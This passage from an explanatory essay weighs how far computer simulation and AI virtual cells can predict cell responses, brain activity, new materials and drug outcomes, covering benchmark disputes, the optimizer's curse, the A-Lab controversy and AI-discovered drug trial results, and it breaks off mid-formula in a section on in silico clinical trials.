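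Even in this bacterium, nobody knows what all the parts do. In 2019, *Kinetic Modeling of the Genetic Information Processes in a Minimal Cell* classed 91 of Syn3A's 452 protein-coding genes as "unclear". A 2026 study of its close relative Syn3.0, *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*, still puts the unexplained share at about 15%, although nearly all of that cell's proteins are essential. A whole-cell model can represent such a protein only as an object that takes up space and material, because its function is unknown. Predicting what happens when genes are deleted or the food supply changes would be a tougher test of the model than matching a normal cell cycle.

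A human cell has about 20,000 protein-coding genes, 44 times as many as Syn3A. Syn3A is about 400 nanometres across, according to the figures in *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy*, so its volume is about 0.03 cubic micrometres. A human cell growing in a dish might have a volume of 2,000 cubic micrometres, 60,000 times as much, and takes about a day to divide, 14 times as long. If the computation grew in proportion to volume and time, simulating one human cell cycle would take about 24,000 years on a single graphics processor, or about three months on 100,000. AI companies own clusters of that size, so computing power is a lesser obstacle to a whole-cell model of a human cell. The main one is that nobody has measured how fast most of the reactions run, or even listed them all.

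### State, an AI virtual cell

AI virtual cells work without reaction rates. One of the best known is State, which the Arc Institute, a research non-profit in California, released in June 2025.

*Arc Institute Virtual Cell AI* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) describes the two parts of State. Arc trained the first, Embedding, on 167 million unperturbed cells. It turns a cell's gene activity into a shorter list of numbers, so that similar cells get similar lists. Arc trained the second, Transition, on more than 100 million perturbed cells from 70 cell lines, which are populations of cells that keep growing in the laboratory. Transition takes a set of unperturbed cells and a label for the perturbation, and predicts a set of perturbed cells.

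It works on sets because biologists rarely have before-and-after measurements of the same cell. Training therefore compares the predicted set with a real treated set as a whole. It uses a distance of the form

D = 2·E‖x − y‖ − E‖x − x′‖ − E‖y − y′‖,

where x and x′ are predicted cells, y and y′ are real ones, and E means the average over all such pairs. D is zero only when the two sets have the same distribution. A network can therefore learn that a drug pushes a third of the cells into a new state without learning which third.

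State can use data on untreated cells to predict how a drug or a gene change would affect their gene activity, even if its training data didn't show how that cell type responds to such changes. It doesn't predict a cell's shape, movement or effects on neighbouring cells. Nexithon Technologies reports Arc's finding that State beats every published method at its task. Much simpler models have since outperformed State in some tests.

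### Do the models beat simple arithmetic?

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep-learning models that came before State. They first used an experiment in which biologists had turned up 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in leukaemia cells. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then had to predict the other half. The team repeated this with five random splits. For comparison it used an "additive" rule, which adds the effects of the two single genes on a logarithmic scale:

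y<sub>AB</sub> = y<sub>A</sub> + y<sub>B</sub> − y<sub>0</sub>,

where y<sub>0</sub> is gene activity in untreated cells. This rule uses no data on pairs at all, and every deep model had a substantially larger error.

A simulator would be most valuable for the exceptions, where two genes together do something that their separate effects don't suggest. The team found 5,035 such interactions among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene. None of the deep models was better at finding them than a baseline that always predicts no change. For most genes, three of the models gave the same prediction whatever the perturbation.

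In three datasets, the team then tested predictions for single-gene perturbations that were missing from the training data. No deep model consistently did better than predicting the average response to the training perturbations, or than a simple linear model. The linear model describes each measured gene and each perturbation with ten numbers and fits one matrix that connects them. Its predictions improved when the ten numbers for each perturbation came from a perturbation experiment in another cell line. Learning from huge collections of undisturbed cells helped only slightly, which fits the earlier point about observation and intervention.

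Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) at Pfizer also found a simple baseline that beat the best deep learning models (*Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*). *Systema*, published in *Nature Biotechnology*, compared three well-known methods with simple averages on ten datasets and found that the methods performed about as well as the averages.

Other researchers blamed the scoring. Suppose a perturbation changes 30 out of 10,000 genes by 0.5 units each, and measurement noise adds an error of about 0.1 to every gene. A perfect model's squared errors add up to 100, all from noise, while a model that predicts no change scores 107.5, so the perfect model looks only 7% better. *Diversity by Design* (2025) argues that the same imbalance in training drives models towards predicting the average for everything, and that giving more weight to the genes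 that respond improves the models.

Miller and colleagues, in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, checked 13 scoring methods on 14 datasets. For each method, they measured the gap in score between a deliberately uninformative prediction and a very good one built from duplicate data. The gap was often small for squared error and for a common correlation score that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had also used. On scores that separated the two predictions well, deep models beat the average and the linear baselines, and sometimes even the additive rule.

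This reply is right that some scores could hardly have detected a good model. But it shows only that deep models beat weak baselines, and researchers have since found stronger simple models. *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction* (2026) tested 11 methods, including State, on a cell line absent from their training data. A linear model that used gene descriptions from a language model reached a correlation of 0.515, compared with 0.460 for the best deep model, which was the paper's own. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) presents a linear model that takes at most minutes to fit on an ordinary processor and predicts responses in new cell lines better than State does.

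Scoring mistakes can also favour complicated models or produce rankings that mean little. *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues, 2026) examines the common practice of copying one predicted profile many times to match the number of real cells. The statistical test treats the copies as independent evidence. With 100 copies and 100 control cells, the test statistic is about 7.6 times too large, so tiny predicted effects look significant. Changing the number of genes counted in one popular score changed the winner in 87% of comparisons. When the team limited the influence of this error, the best of its eight methods was a random forest (an older technique that averages many decision trees) that used a public catalogue of what genes do.

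CellGemma is the best evidence that large models can do better. Wang and colleagues trained it to predict only how a response differs from the average, so learning the average wouldn't improve its score. Its advantage over predicting the average response varied a lot. For unfamiliar drugs in one large dataset, its predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the real changes, compared with 0.26 for the average. For unfamiliar genes in the stem cells from Arc's 2025 competition, the correlations were 0.16 and 0.11.

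*Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, calls the dispute undecided and recommends choosing the score to suit the intended use. That seems sensible, because a biologist who wants to know which drug will raise one surface marker doesn't need correct predictions for the other 20,000 genes.

### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute started an annual competition in 2025, modelled on the blind tests that AlphaFold won. The institute measured about 300,000 human stem cells after turning down 300 genes, one per cell, and kept some of the results secret for teams to predict. More than 1,200 teams submitted predictions. The institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that the models were "not yet consistently outperforming naive baselines across all metrics". The winners, from the company BioMap Research, combined a neural network with simple statistics,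 such as how often each gene responds to any perturbation. They explained that purely AI-based approaches had not reliably beaten statistical baselines.

Three scores decided the ranking. The first measured the average error across all genes. Almost every entry did worse on it than a baseline that predicts the average, but the rules did not penalise this, so the leading teams concentrated on the other two. The second measured whether a model found the right set of affected genes. The third measured whether each predicted effect p was closer to the true effect t of its own perturbation than to the true effects of other perturbations, using the distance Σ|p<sub>g</sub> − t<sub>g</sub>| over all genes g.

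This distance has a loophole. If a team multiplies its predictions by a large number s, the distance becomes

sΣ|p<sub>g</sub>| − Σ sign(p<sub>g</sub>)t<sub>g</sub>.

The first term is the same for every perturbation, so the ranking depends only on whether the team predicted the right direction for the genes that changed most. Exaggerated predictions therefore scored better, and the error they added to the unpenalised score did not count against them. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) reports that in some cases transformed random data scored higher than the top models.

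Arc replied that the top teams still needed real biological signal to do well on the affected genes. Turbine, a competitor, agrees in *How did we get a regression model to the top* that the scoring was a reasonable first attempt. But Turbine entered a regression model, and pablormier's *14th place in the Arc Virtual Cell Challenge* describes a small model that trained in minutes. The first competition was therefore fairly strong evidence that large models had no decisive advantage, but weak evidence about which models capture how cells work.

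Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) sets out a harder task for that year, judged by six scores. Teams had to predict the effects of turning down genes in cell lines for which they were given data only on untreated cells, though they could train on any other data. Arc chose this task because biologists can't perturb many of the cells they care about, such as rare cells and diseased cells that won't grow faithfully in a dish.

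DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports the November results of Arc's virtual cell competition. The sequencing company Illumina won with a combined score of 0.440. FlowState, a team of two independent researchers, came second with 0.335, and the next five teams were within 0.02 of that score. The leading teams all started from real experiments. Other laboratories had already reduced the activity of 298 of the 300 test genes in two other cell lines, so the teams adjusted those results for the new cells. Xaira Therapeutics, which came third, had a large model trained on more than 37 million cells, but it also combined the model's output with earlier experiments and corrected it statistically.

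Illumina's large lead may come more from its data than from its method. Illumina (2026) credits its Billion Cell Atlas, which records perturbations in more than 200 cell lines. The company combined conflicting experiments using a statistical technique that medical researchers use to pool clinical trials. FlowState had only public data, but it cleaned and aligned 222 datasets from 128 studies. One competition can't separate the effects of data and method, because every team differed in both.

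Arc's analysis found that the best models could predict the response that cell types share, but not what is specific to each type. When the same gene was made less active in two cell lines, the measured responses had a similarity of 0.55, while the predicted responses had similarities of 0.77 to 0.89. Measurement noise may explain part of this gap, since it makes real responses look less alike than they are. But the models also predicted far too many affected genes. A typical perturbation significantly affected 22 to 44 genes, while Illumina's model predicted about 500. Accuracy fell on a brain-tumour line whose cells react more strongly than those of the other lines. David Burke, who advises Arc on AI, said that the models don't yet improve much on simply using measurements from another cell line.

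### Worms and flies

Simulating an animal means connecting simulated cells. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* seems ideal to start with because it is a millimetre long and has 302 neurons, whose wiring map was published in 1986. In 2011 an international group of volunteers founded OpenWorm to simulate the whole animal, cell by cell. They built a detailed body that swims when programmers send a rhythm to its muscles, and separate software for simulating the neurons. They have not produced a worm whose full range of behaviour comes from its simulated cells. In 2024 a team in Beijing adjusted the connections between 136 simulated neurons to fit recordings of real ones, then connected the neurons to a simulated body, which zigzagged towards food as real worms do.

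The wiring map lacks much of what a simulation needs. It shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly a signal passes between them or whether it excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues activated the worm's neurons one by one and recorded how the others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs of neurons. The responses differed from predictions based on the map, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach other neurons without a direct connection.

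Fruit flies have been more rewarding, although their brains are hundreds of times larger. In 2024 researchers published a map of an adult fly's brain with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a simulation by giving every neuron the same simple rule,

τ dV/dt = V<sub>0</sub> − V + I.

Each neuron's voltage V drifts back to its resting value V<sub>0</sub> over a time τ. If input I from other neurons pushes V up to a threshold, the neuron fires. The size of the input depends on the number of connections, and whether it raises or lowers V depends on the chemical that the sending neuron probably releases. By activating the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the team identified others that make the fly extend its mouthparts to feed. Experiments on real flies confirmed most of the predictions they tested.

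Shiu's team studied short paths from a sense to a movement, where the wiring largely determines the response. Their simulated brain is silent until someone stimulates it. It has no hunger, hormones or learning, so it can't predict what a fly will do over an afternoon. Another group, led by Janne Lappalainen, took the connections of the fly's visual system from a map and trained their unknown strengths until the network could detect motion. The simulated neurons then behaved like the real ones in 26 earlier studies. A map and a learned model can therefore each supply information the other lacks, at least where researchers know what the circuit is for.

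### The Blue Brain and Human Brain Projects

The neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005 to reconstruct a brain in a supercomputer, neuron by neuron. In 2009 he told a conference that a human brain was possible within ten years. By 2015 his team had simulated a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's brain, containing about 31,000 neurons. A human brain has more than two million times as many. The team had measured only a small sample of the cells and their 37 million connections, and used rules to fill in the rest. The simulated tissue produced several patterns of activity that experimenters had seen in real tissue. The project ended in 2024.

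The European Union also backed Markram's plan, launching the Human Brain Project in 2013 with a budget of about €1 billion over ten years. Its most famous goal was to simulate the whole human brain. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's narrow focus and management. A mediator largely agreed with them, Markram lost control of the project, and the new leaders turned it towards shared databases and tools. By the time it ended in 2023, it had spent about €600 million and produced a detailed atlas of the brain, computing services for researchers and new kinds of brain-inspired chip, but it had not simulated a human brain.

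The plan failed mainly because nobody could measure the strengths of the trillions of connections in a human brain. Faster computers could run more neurons but could not provide these values, and a model with that many unknowns can produce lifelike activity for the wrong reasons. There was also no agreed measurement to show whether a simulated brain was correct. Management made things worse, but better managers would still have lacked the data.

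One of the most practical results came from a much cruder simulation. Viktor Jirsa and colleagues describe each region of a patient's brain with a few equations, connect the regions using the patient's scans, and fit the model to recordings of the patient's seizures. Surgeons can use the model to help decide which tissue to remove, and French hospitals began a clinical trial of the method in 2019. The model ignores individual neurons, but it helps with a specific decision, and doctors can check its predictions against what happens after surgery.

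Researchers have also built learned simulators of brain activity. In 2025 Andreas Tolias's group trained a network on brain recordings from mice watching films. It predicted how neurons would respond to new films and to simple patterns unlike anything in its training. As with State, its success depends on recording the real system under many conditions. The network also doesn't show what would happen if a drug or disease changed the brain itself.

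### From one type of cell to a patient

An AI virtual cell that perfectly predicted gene activity in one cell line would still be predicting RNA, and proteins do most of a cell's work. A drug can block an enzyme within seconds while the amount of the enzyme's RNA stays the same. Gene activity often changes later as the cell reacts, so it is a useful but incomplete clue to what the drug has done.

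Different types of cell may react differently to the same drug. Vemurafenib blocks a mutant form of a growth protein called BRAF. In a large trial, it shrank tumours in about half of the melanoma patients with the mutation, but in a small trial, it did so in only about 5% of colon-cancer patients with the same mutation. Colon-cancer cells respond to the drug by switching on another growth signal, which melanoma cells mostly lack. The models in the 2026 Challenge tended to miss this kind of difference between cell types.

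Organs also change the drug. Prontosil, one of the first antibacterial drugs, cured infected mice in the 1930s but did nothing to bacteria in a dish. The body breaks it down and releases the active ingredient, so a perfect simulation of the bacteria alone would have led researchers to reject it. A simulator of tissues would also need to cover how cells signal to one another, how blood delivers a drug and how the immune system reacts. The data for State and competing models come mostly from cells grown in dishes, without any of these processes.

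CellGemma helped to find compounds that raise the tumour marker GPNMB, but so far they have worked only on cells in a dish. A doctor would still need to know whether a safe dose delivers enough of the compound to the tumour, and whether the compound also raises GPNMB on healthy cells, which the engineered immune cells might then attack.

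## Choosing drugs and materials with an imperfect simulator

The search for compounds that raise GPNMB followed the usual method for using a simulator. Researchers generate many candidates, score them with the simulator, and test the best-scoring ones in a laboratory. The quality of the final choice depends on how many candidates they score and, usually much more, on how accurate the scores are.

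### What accuracy is worth

Suppose each candidate has a true quality Q, such as how well a molecule would work in patients, and a simulated score S. Both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the correlation between them is ρ, then

Q = ρS + √(1 − ρ²)·ε,

where ε is random noise that has nothing to do with the score. A researcher who picks the highest of n scores gets a high S but only an average ε, which is zero. The expected quality of the pick is therefore

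E[Q] = ρ·E[max of n],

where E[max of n] is the expected value of the highest of n random draws from the bell curve.

For 1,000 candidates, E[max of n] is about 3.24, so with a correlation of 0.4, the pick is on average 1.30 standard deviations better than a typical candidate. Increasing the correlation to 0.6 raises the average gain to 1.94. To do as well with a correlation of 0.4, a researcher would have to score a million candidates, for which E[max of n] is about 4.86.

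Extra candidates help so little because the expected quality of the top-scoring candidate grows only about as fast as √(2 ln n), where n is the number of candidates, while it is directly proportional to ρ, the correlation between the simulator's scores and true quality. A researcher who screened 1,000 candidates with a perfect simulator would expect to find one 3.24 standard deviations above average. Matching that with a correlation of 0.4 would take about two quadrillion candidates.

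Averages slightly understate the value of the large search. Suppose only the best one in 1,000 candidates would make a usable drug. With 1,000 candidates, the top pick is then usable about 3% of the time if the correlation is 0.4 and 8% of the time if it is 0.6. With a million candidates and a correlation of 0.4, the top pick is usable about 11% of the time. By this measure, raising the correlation by 0.1 helps roughly as much as scoring ten times as many candidates.

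Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, used the same kind of model to study drug development, where ρ is the predictive validity of a test. Over much of the range they examined, raising ρ by 0.1 improved decisions more than increasing the number of candidates tenfold. They point out that most people in drug discovery would consider the first change small, perhaps too small to measure, and the second large.

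They also found that speed and accuracy each make the other more valuable. In the formula above, going from 1,000 candidates to a million adds only 0.16 to the expected quality if the correlation is 0.1, but 1.46 if it is 0.9. So faster simulation, which the argument for rapid progress relies on, would help a great deal once simulators were accurate, but helps little before then.

Several mediocre tests do not easily make up for the lack of a good one. Scannell and Bosley considered a case where a tenth of the candidates are good and each test passes the top tenth. One test with a correlation of 0.9 finds one good candidate for every 14 that enter the process. Two tests with correlations of 0.7 need 33 candidates, and three with correlations of 0.6 need 70. An extra test can even make the choices worse if it mostly agrees with an earlier test and has little connection with the final outcome.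 A simulator trained to predict results in mice could have this problem, because it might reproduce those results almost perfectly and still add nothing to what they already show about people.

### Eroom's law

The drug industry has already tried making its searches much faster. Between the 1980s and the 1990s, combinatorial chemistry let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year. DNA sequencing became over a billion times faster after the 1970s, and the cost of testing compounds against a protein fell tenfold after the mid-1990s. Yet from 1950 to 2010, the number of new drugs approved in the US per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved about every nine years, so the cost of each new drug rose nearly a hundredfold. This trend is called Eroom's law, which reverses the name of Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip.

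Scannell and Bosley suggest that as the tests got cheaper, they also got worse at predicting what works in people. Tests that predict well lead to good treatments, and researchers then no longer need those tests. For example, tests in infected mice predict fairly well which antibiotics will cure people, and drug companies found many antibiotics decades ago. Researchers are left with the diseases for which they have only poor tests, such as Alzheimer's. Scannell and Bosley also suspect that companies became too keen on testing molecules against isolated proteins, which is fast but often a poor guide to how patients will respond.

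This is a hypothesis, and it is hard to check. Measuring predictive validity properly would mean giving people many drug candidates, including ones that failed the earlier tests. Other explanations are plausible too. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues also blamed stricter regulators and the "better than the Beatles" problem, where a new drug has to compete with all the good old ones. Both would raise costs even if the tests were as good as ever.

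Events since 2010 give the hypothesis some support. In 2020 Michael Ringel and colleagues reported that the long fall in productivity had stopped, and attributed much of the change to better information about the causes of disease. Some of this information comes from human genetics. If people born with a less active version of a protein rarely get a disease, a drug that blocks the protein may well prevent or treat it. Eric Minikel and colleagues found in 2024 that drugs with this kind of genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to succeed in clinical development as those without it, a clearer effect than any increase in screening speed has had.

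### The optimizer's curse

The candidate that a simulator ranks first is usually both good and overrated, so it tends to disappoint. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006, and showed that it happens even when the estimates are correct on average. The disappointment grows with the number of candidates searched. If the correlation between score and quality is 0.4, the best-scoring of 1,000 candidates has an expected score of 3.24 and an expected quality of 1.30. For the best-scoring of a million, the figures are 4.86 and 1.94, so the gap between score and quality grows from 1.94 to 2.92. A researcher can correct the expectation by multiplying every score by the correlation, but this doesn't change which candidate ranks first.

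Unlike in this simple model, a larger search can be harmful in reality, because some simulators are badly wrong about a few candidates. Suppose a simulator gives absurdly high scores to one useless molecule in 10,000. A list of 1,000 molecules probably contains none of these. A list of a million contains about 100, and they take the top 100 places. If the laboratory can run only 100 tests, all of them will fail, and the researchers would have done better with the shorter list.

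Something like this happens in docking, where a program fits each molecule into a pocket on a protein and estimates how tightly it would bind. Jiankun Lyu, John Irwin and Brian Shoichet found in 2023 that as virtual collections grew from millions to billions of molecules, scoring errors accounted for more of the top-ranking ones. They also found that fairly simple checks could remove many of these misranked molecules.

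Larger searches can still help. Fangyu Liu, Shoichet and colleagues docked 1.7 billion molecules against a bacterial enzyme and tested 1,521 of them in the laboratory. The share that worked was about twice that in an earlier search of 99 million molecules, although the earlier search tested only 44. Scoring 17 times as many molecules only doubled the success rate, but that is worthwhile when scoring takes little computation.

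The best remedy for the optimizer's curse is to alternate between computation and experiment. Researchers test a first batch of top-scoring candidates, retrain the simulator on the results, and search again. These tests are unusually informative, because they check the simulator exactly where the search has relied on it most. If the 100 useless molecules in the example share some chemical feature, the failed tests will teach the simulator to mark down every molecule that has it. Many teams choose each batch with a rule such as

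a(x) = μ(x) + κσ(x),

where μ is the predicted quality of candidate x, σ is the simulator's uncertainty about it, and κ sets how much the team is willing to spend on learning. With κ at zero, they test only what already looks best. A larger κ sends them to candidates the simulator knows little about. The drawback is that each round has to wait for the laboratory, however fast the simulator is.

### Crystals on the computer and in the furnace

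In 2023 Amil Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a loop of this kind in GNoME, a project to predict new crystals. They trained a neural network to estimate the energy of hypothetical crystals. They counted a crystal as stable if no combination of known materials made of the same elements had a lower energy. They checked the network's best candidates with density functional theory (DFT), added the results to the training data, and repeated the process. The share of candidates that DFT confirmed as stable rose from under 6% at first to more than 80% after six rounds. The project predicted 2.2 million crystals, and the team singled out about 380,000 of them as the most stable.

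But the checks in this loop were also simulations, so they could not correct DFT's errors. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals, which is enough to show that the predictions are often right. Those 736 are a tiny share of the total, though, and crystals that chemists had already made may be easier cases than the rest.

Making a predicted crystal is far slower than predicting one. In *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* (Dairaghi, 2026), the materials scientist Basita Das estimates that a chemist might produce one or two new materials in five years. The article describes a smaller project, led by Joseph Montoya of the Toyota Research Institute, whose computer screening cost about $2.50 per compound identified. His team removed compounds with rare or toxic elements, chose six to pursue, and reported one new crystal, made of calcium, ruthenium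 and oxygen.

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory was supposed to remove this bottleneck. Its software chooses recipes from the scientific literature, and robots mix the powders, heat them and examine the product with X-rays. If the X-ray pattern doesn't match the target, the software changes the recipe and the robots try again. In November 2023 the team reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

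Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, objected almost immediately, and Chemistry World reports that Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then joined him for a fuller analysis. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined each claimed compound, including two more that the A-Lab had made with human help. They concluded that none was new, because the software had misidentified most of the products and the few it identified correctly were already known.

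The most common problem was disorder. Table salt and potassium chloride, for example, can form a single crystal in which sodium and potassium atoms are scattered at random over the same positions. Such a crystal is difficult to simulate, so most predictions give each element its own set of positions in a repeating pattern. But similar atoms often mix in a hot furnace, producing a disordered compound that chemists may have known for decades. Leeman and colleagues thought this probably explained two-thirds of the A-Lab's successes. X-rays don't always distinguish ordered crystals from disordered ones, because two elements with similar numbers of electrons scatter X-rays almost equally.

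A search can exploit a gap in a simulator. The A-Lab team, for example, looked for compounds that were stable in simulations and listed in its database as purely theoretical. The database contained no disordered compounds, so an ordered version of a known disordered material could pass as new. Leeman and colleagues found similar cases in the small part of GNoME they examined.

In January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues on the A-Lab team published *Author Correction*, explaining that they had meant the compounds were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They dropped one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. They also reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 successes, with four inconclusive. The two groups still disagree about how many products the software identified correctly, but the A-Lab team no longer claims 41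 discoveries. The engineering is still impressive, since the robots made dozens of compounds in under three weeks without a chemist. According to Dairaghi, the team has since changed its software to send ambiguous X-ray results to a human expert.

Even a real and stable new crystal may be useless. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the GNoME predictions in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many contained scarce radioactive elements that manufacturers would avoid. GNoME's developers had searched for stability, which is easy to calculate, but a battery maker also needs a material that conducts ions, survives thousands of charges and costs little to produce.

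### Zasocitinib: a better molecule for a known target

In drug discovery, the strongest case for simulation so far is zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, an immune disease that causes scaly patches on the skin. It blocks TYK2, a protein that helps pass on inflammatory signals. Such a drug is hard to design because TYK2 closely resembles three other proteins, the JAK kinases, and drugs that block those can cause serious side effects. The biotech company Nimbus Therapeutics designed zasocitinib with Schrödinger, which develops physics-based simulations of molecules.

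One of their main tools was free energy perturbation, which uses molecular dynamics to predict how a small change to a molecule affects its binding. The computer gradually turns molecule A into molecule B while it sits in the protein, and then does the same in water. The difference in binding energy is

ΔΔG = ΔG<sub>protein</sub> − ΔG<sub>water</sub>,

where each ΔG is the free energy needed for the change in that setting. Comparing two similar molecules is much easier than calculating how tightly one of them binds, because many of the errors cancel. In favourable cases the predictions are off by about 1 kilocalorie per mole, which corresponds to a fivefold error in binding strength. This is good enough to tell chemists which of hundreds of variants to make first. Takeda, which bought the drug for $4 billion, says that it is over a million times more selective for TYK2 than for the related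 proteins, according to RTTNews' *Takeda's Phase 3 Study of Oral Zasocitinib in Plaque Psoriasis*.

Zasocitinib has done very well in phase 3, the large trials that come before approval. In two of these, with 693 and 1,108 participants, it beat both a placebo and an older pill, apremilast, and about 30% of the patients who took it had completely clear skin after 16 weeks. Campbell (2026), in *EADV 2026*, reports that in a third trial, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib, a Bristol Myers Squibb pill that also blocks TYK2. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is due to decide on approval in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

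Deucravacitinib blocks the same protein, so the difference between the two drugs must come mostly from the molecules and their doses, which the designers worked on. The comparison doesn't show how much simulation contributed, because nobody knows what the same chemists would have designed without it.

Nimbus also had good evidence, without a simulator, that blocking TYK2 would help patients. People who inherit less active versions of TYK2 have a lower risk of psoriasis, and the TYK2 inhibitor deucravacitinib had already worked in trials. Nimbus used simulation for the part of the problem where the physics is fairly well understood.

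### Rentosertib: a new target as well

Rentosertib is a more ambitious test. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule that blocks it. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a usually fatal buildup of scar tissue in the lungs. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took about 18 months to get from the target to a molecule ready for the safety studies that precede human trials. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* reports that the company's average time from the start of a project to such a molecule has since fallen to 13 months, compared with an industry average of two and a half to four years.

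Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, gave 71 patients either a placebo or one of three doses of the drug for 12 weeks. This phase 2a trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about as common on the drug as on the placebo. It also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a deep breath. The average change was +98.4 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest dose (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and −20.3 millilitres in the 17 on the placebo (−116.1 to 75.6).

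This is encouraging but weak evidence. A rough calculation from those intervals gives a difference of 119 millilitres between the groups, with a 95% interval from just below zero to about 240. The headline figure is also the best result of three doses, so the optimizer's curse applies. It is less severe here than in a search among thousands of molecules, because one would expect the highest dose to work best. A phase 3 trial should settle the question. American Pharmaceutical Review's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* says it will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks, and Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received a dose.

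### Success rates by phase

Two drugs can't show whether simulation and AI improve the odds in general. In 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues tried to measure this by counting trial results for molecules that AI had helped discover. The table compares their count with success rates for the whole industry from 2011 to 2020, which the trade group BIO published.

| Phase | Main question | AI-discovered molecules | Whole industry |
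|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the drug safe enough to continue, and at what dose? | 21 of 24 (88%) | 52% |
| 2 | Does it seem to work in patients? | 4 of 10 (40%) | 29% |

The phase 1 result is probably a real improvement, although part of it may come from companies choosing targets that earlier drugs had already shown to be safe. An improvement in phase 1 makes sense because simulators are best at predicting the properties of a molecule, such as whether it binds to the wrong proteins. The phase 2 result could easily be luck. With only ten trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 74%, and Jayatunga and colleagues describe the rate as comparable to historical averages.

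*How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) gives much the same picture two years later. AI-discovered drugs tend to do better in phase 1, but that advantage may not last in later trials. Verge Genomics' candidate for the nerve disease ALS, VRG50635, recently failed to get beyond an early trial. In 2023 BenevolentAI's eczema drug BEN-2293 proved safe in a phase 2 trial but did not relieve itching or inflammation better than a placebo.

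If phase 1 success rose from 52% to 88% and nothing else changed, the same number of candidates would produce about 1.7 times as many approved drugs. But most drugs that now fail in phase 2 fail because blocking the chosen protein doesn't help enough, and a more accurate simulation of how the drug binds to the protein wouldn't change that.

### Isomorphic Labs in late 2026

Isomorphic Labs has more money than anyone else to try to improve on this record. It has raised $7.7 billion in three rounds, according to *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026). Two of those rounds were the largest in biotech in 2026, according to *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* (Jensen, 2026). Its design engine, IsoDDE, predicts how a molecule fits into a protein and how tightly it binds. In February the company reported that IsoDDE was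 more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult benchmark for predicting this fit in cases unlike a model's training data.

Isomorphic Labs has not yet reported any results in patients. In January 2025 Hassabis hoped to have a drug in clinical trials by the end of that year. In November 2026 the company reported positive preclinical results for cancer and immune diseases, but was still preparing its first drugs for trials. It also plans to spend some of the new money on understanding how diseases work. If that research succeeds, its simulators could help to choose targets as well as molecules, and begin to address the failures in phase 2.

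## Replacing clinical trials with simulated patients

A drug designed on a computer still has to be tested in people, and Kurzweil expects simulators to take over much of that testing too. Regulators already accept simulations in place of some animal tests and small human studies. But no regulator has yet approved a new drug based on how well it worked in simulated patients.

### How an in silico trial works

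*In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* (Balmus, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers usually create virtual patients. They start with a model of part of the body, such as equations for how sugar and insulin move between the gut, blood and tissues. Some parameters are the same for everyone, while others, such as how fast a person clears a drug, vary from patient to patient. Each set of values for the varying parameters makes one virtual patient. Researchers can draw these values at random from the range found in real people, fit them to measurements of one person, or combine the two methods.

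They then add the treatment. For a drug that blocks a channel in heart cells, they might multiply the current through that channel by

1 / (1 + C/IC<sub>50</sub>),

where C is the drug's concentration and IC<sub>50</sub> is the concentration that blocks half the current, which a laboratory has to measure. The computer runs every virtual patient with and without the drug and compares an outcome, such as heart rhythm. Finally, the researchers validate the model against real patients. A simple model takes seconds or minutes per patient, while a detailed three-dimensional heart can take hours on a supercomputer.

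The huge numbers of simulated patients that Kurzweil counts on help less than they seem to. The typical error in a trial's estimate of a drug's benefit is roughly

√(b² + s²/n),

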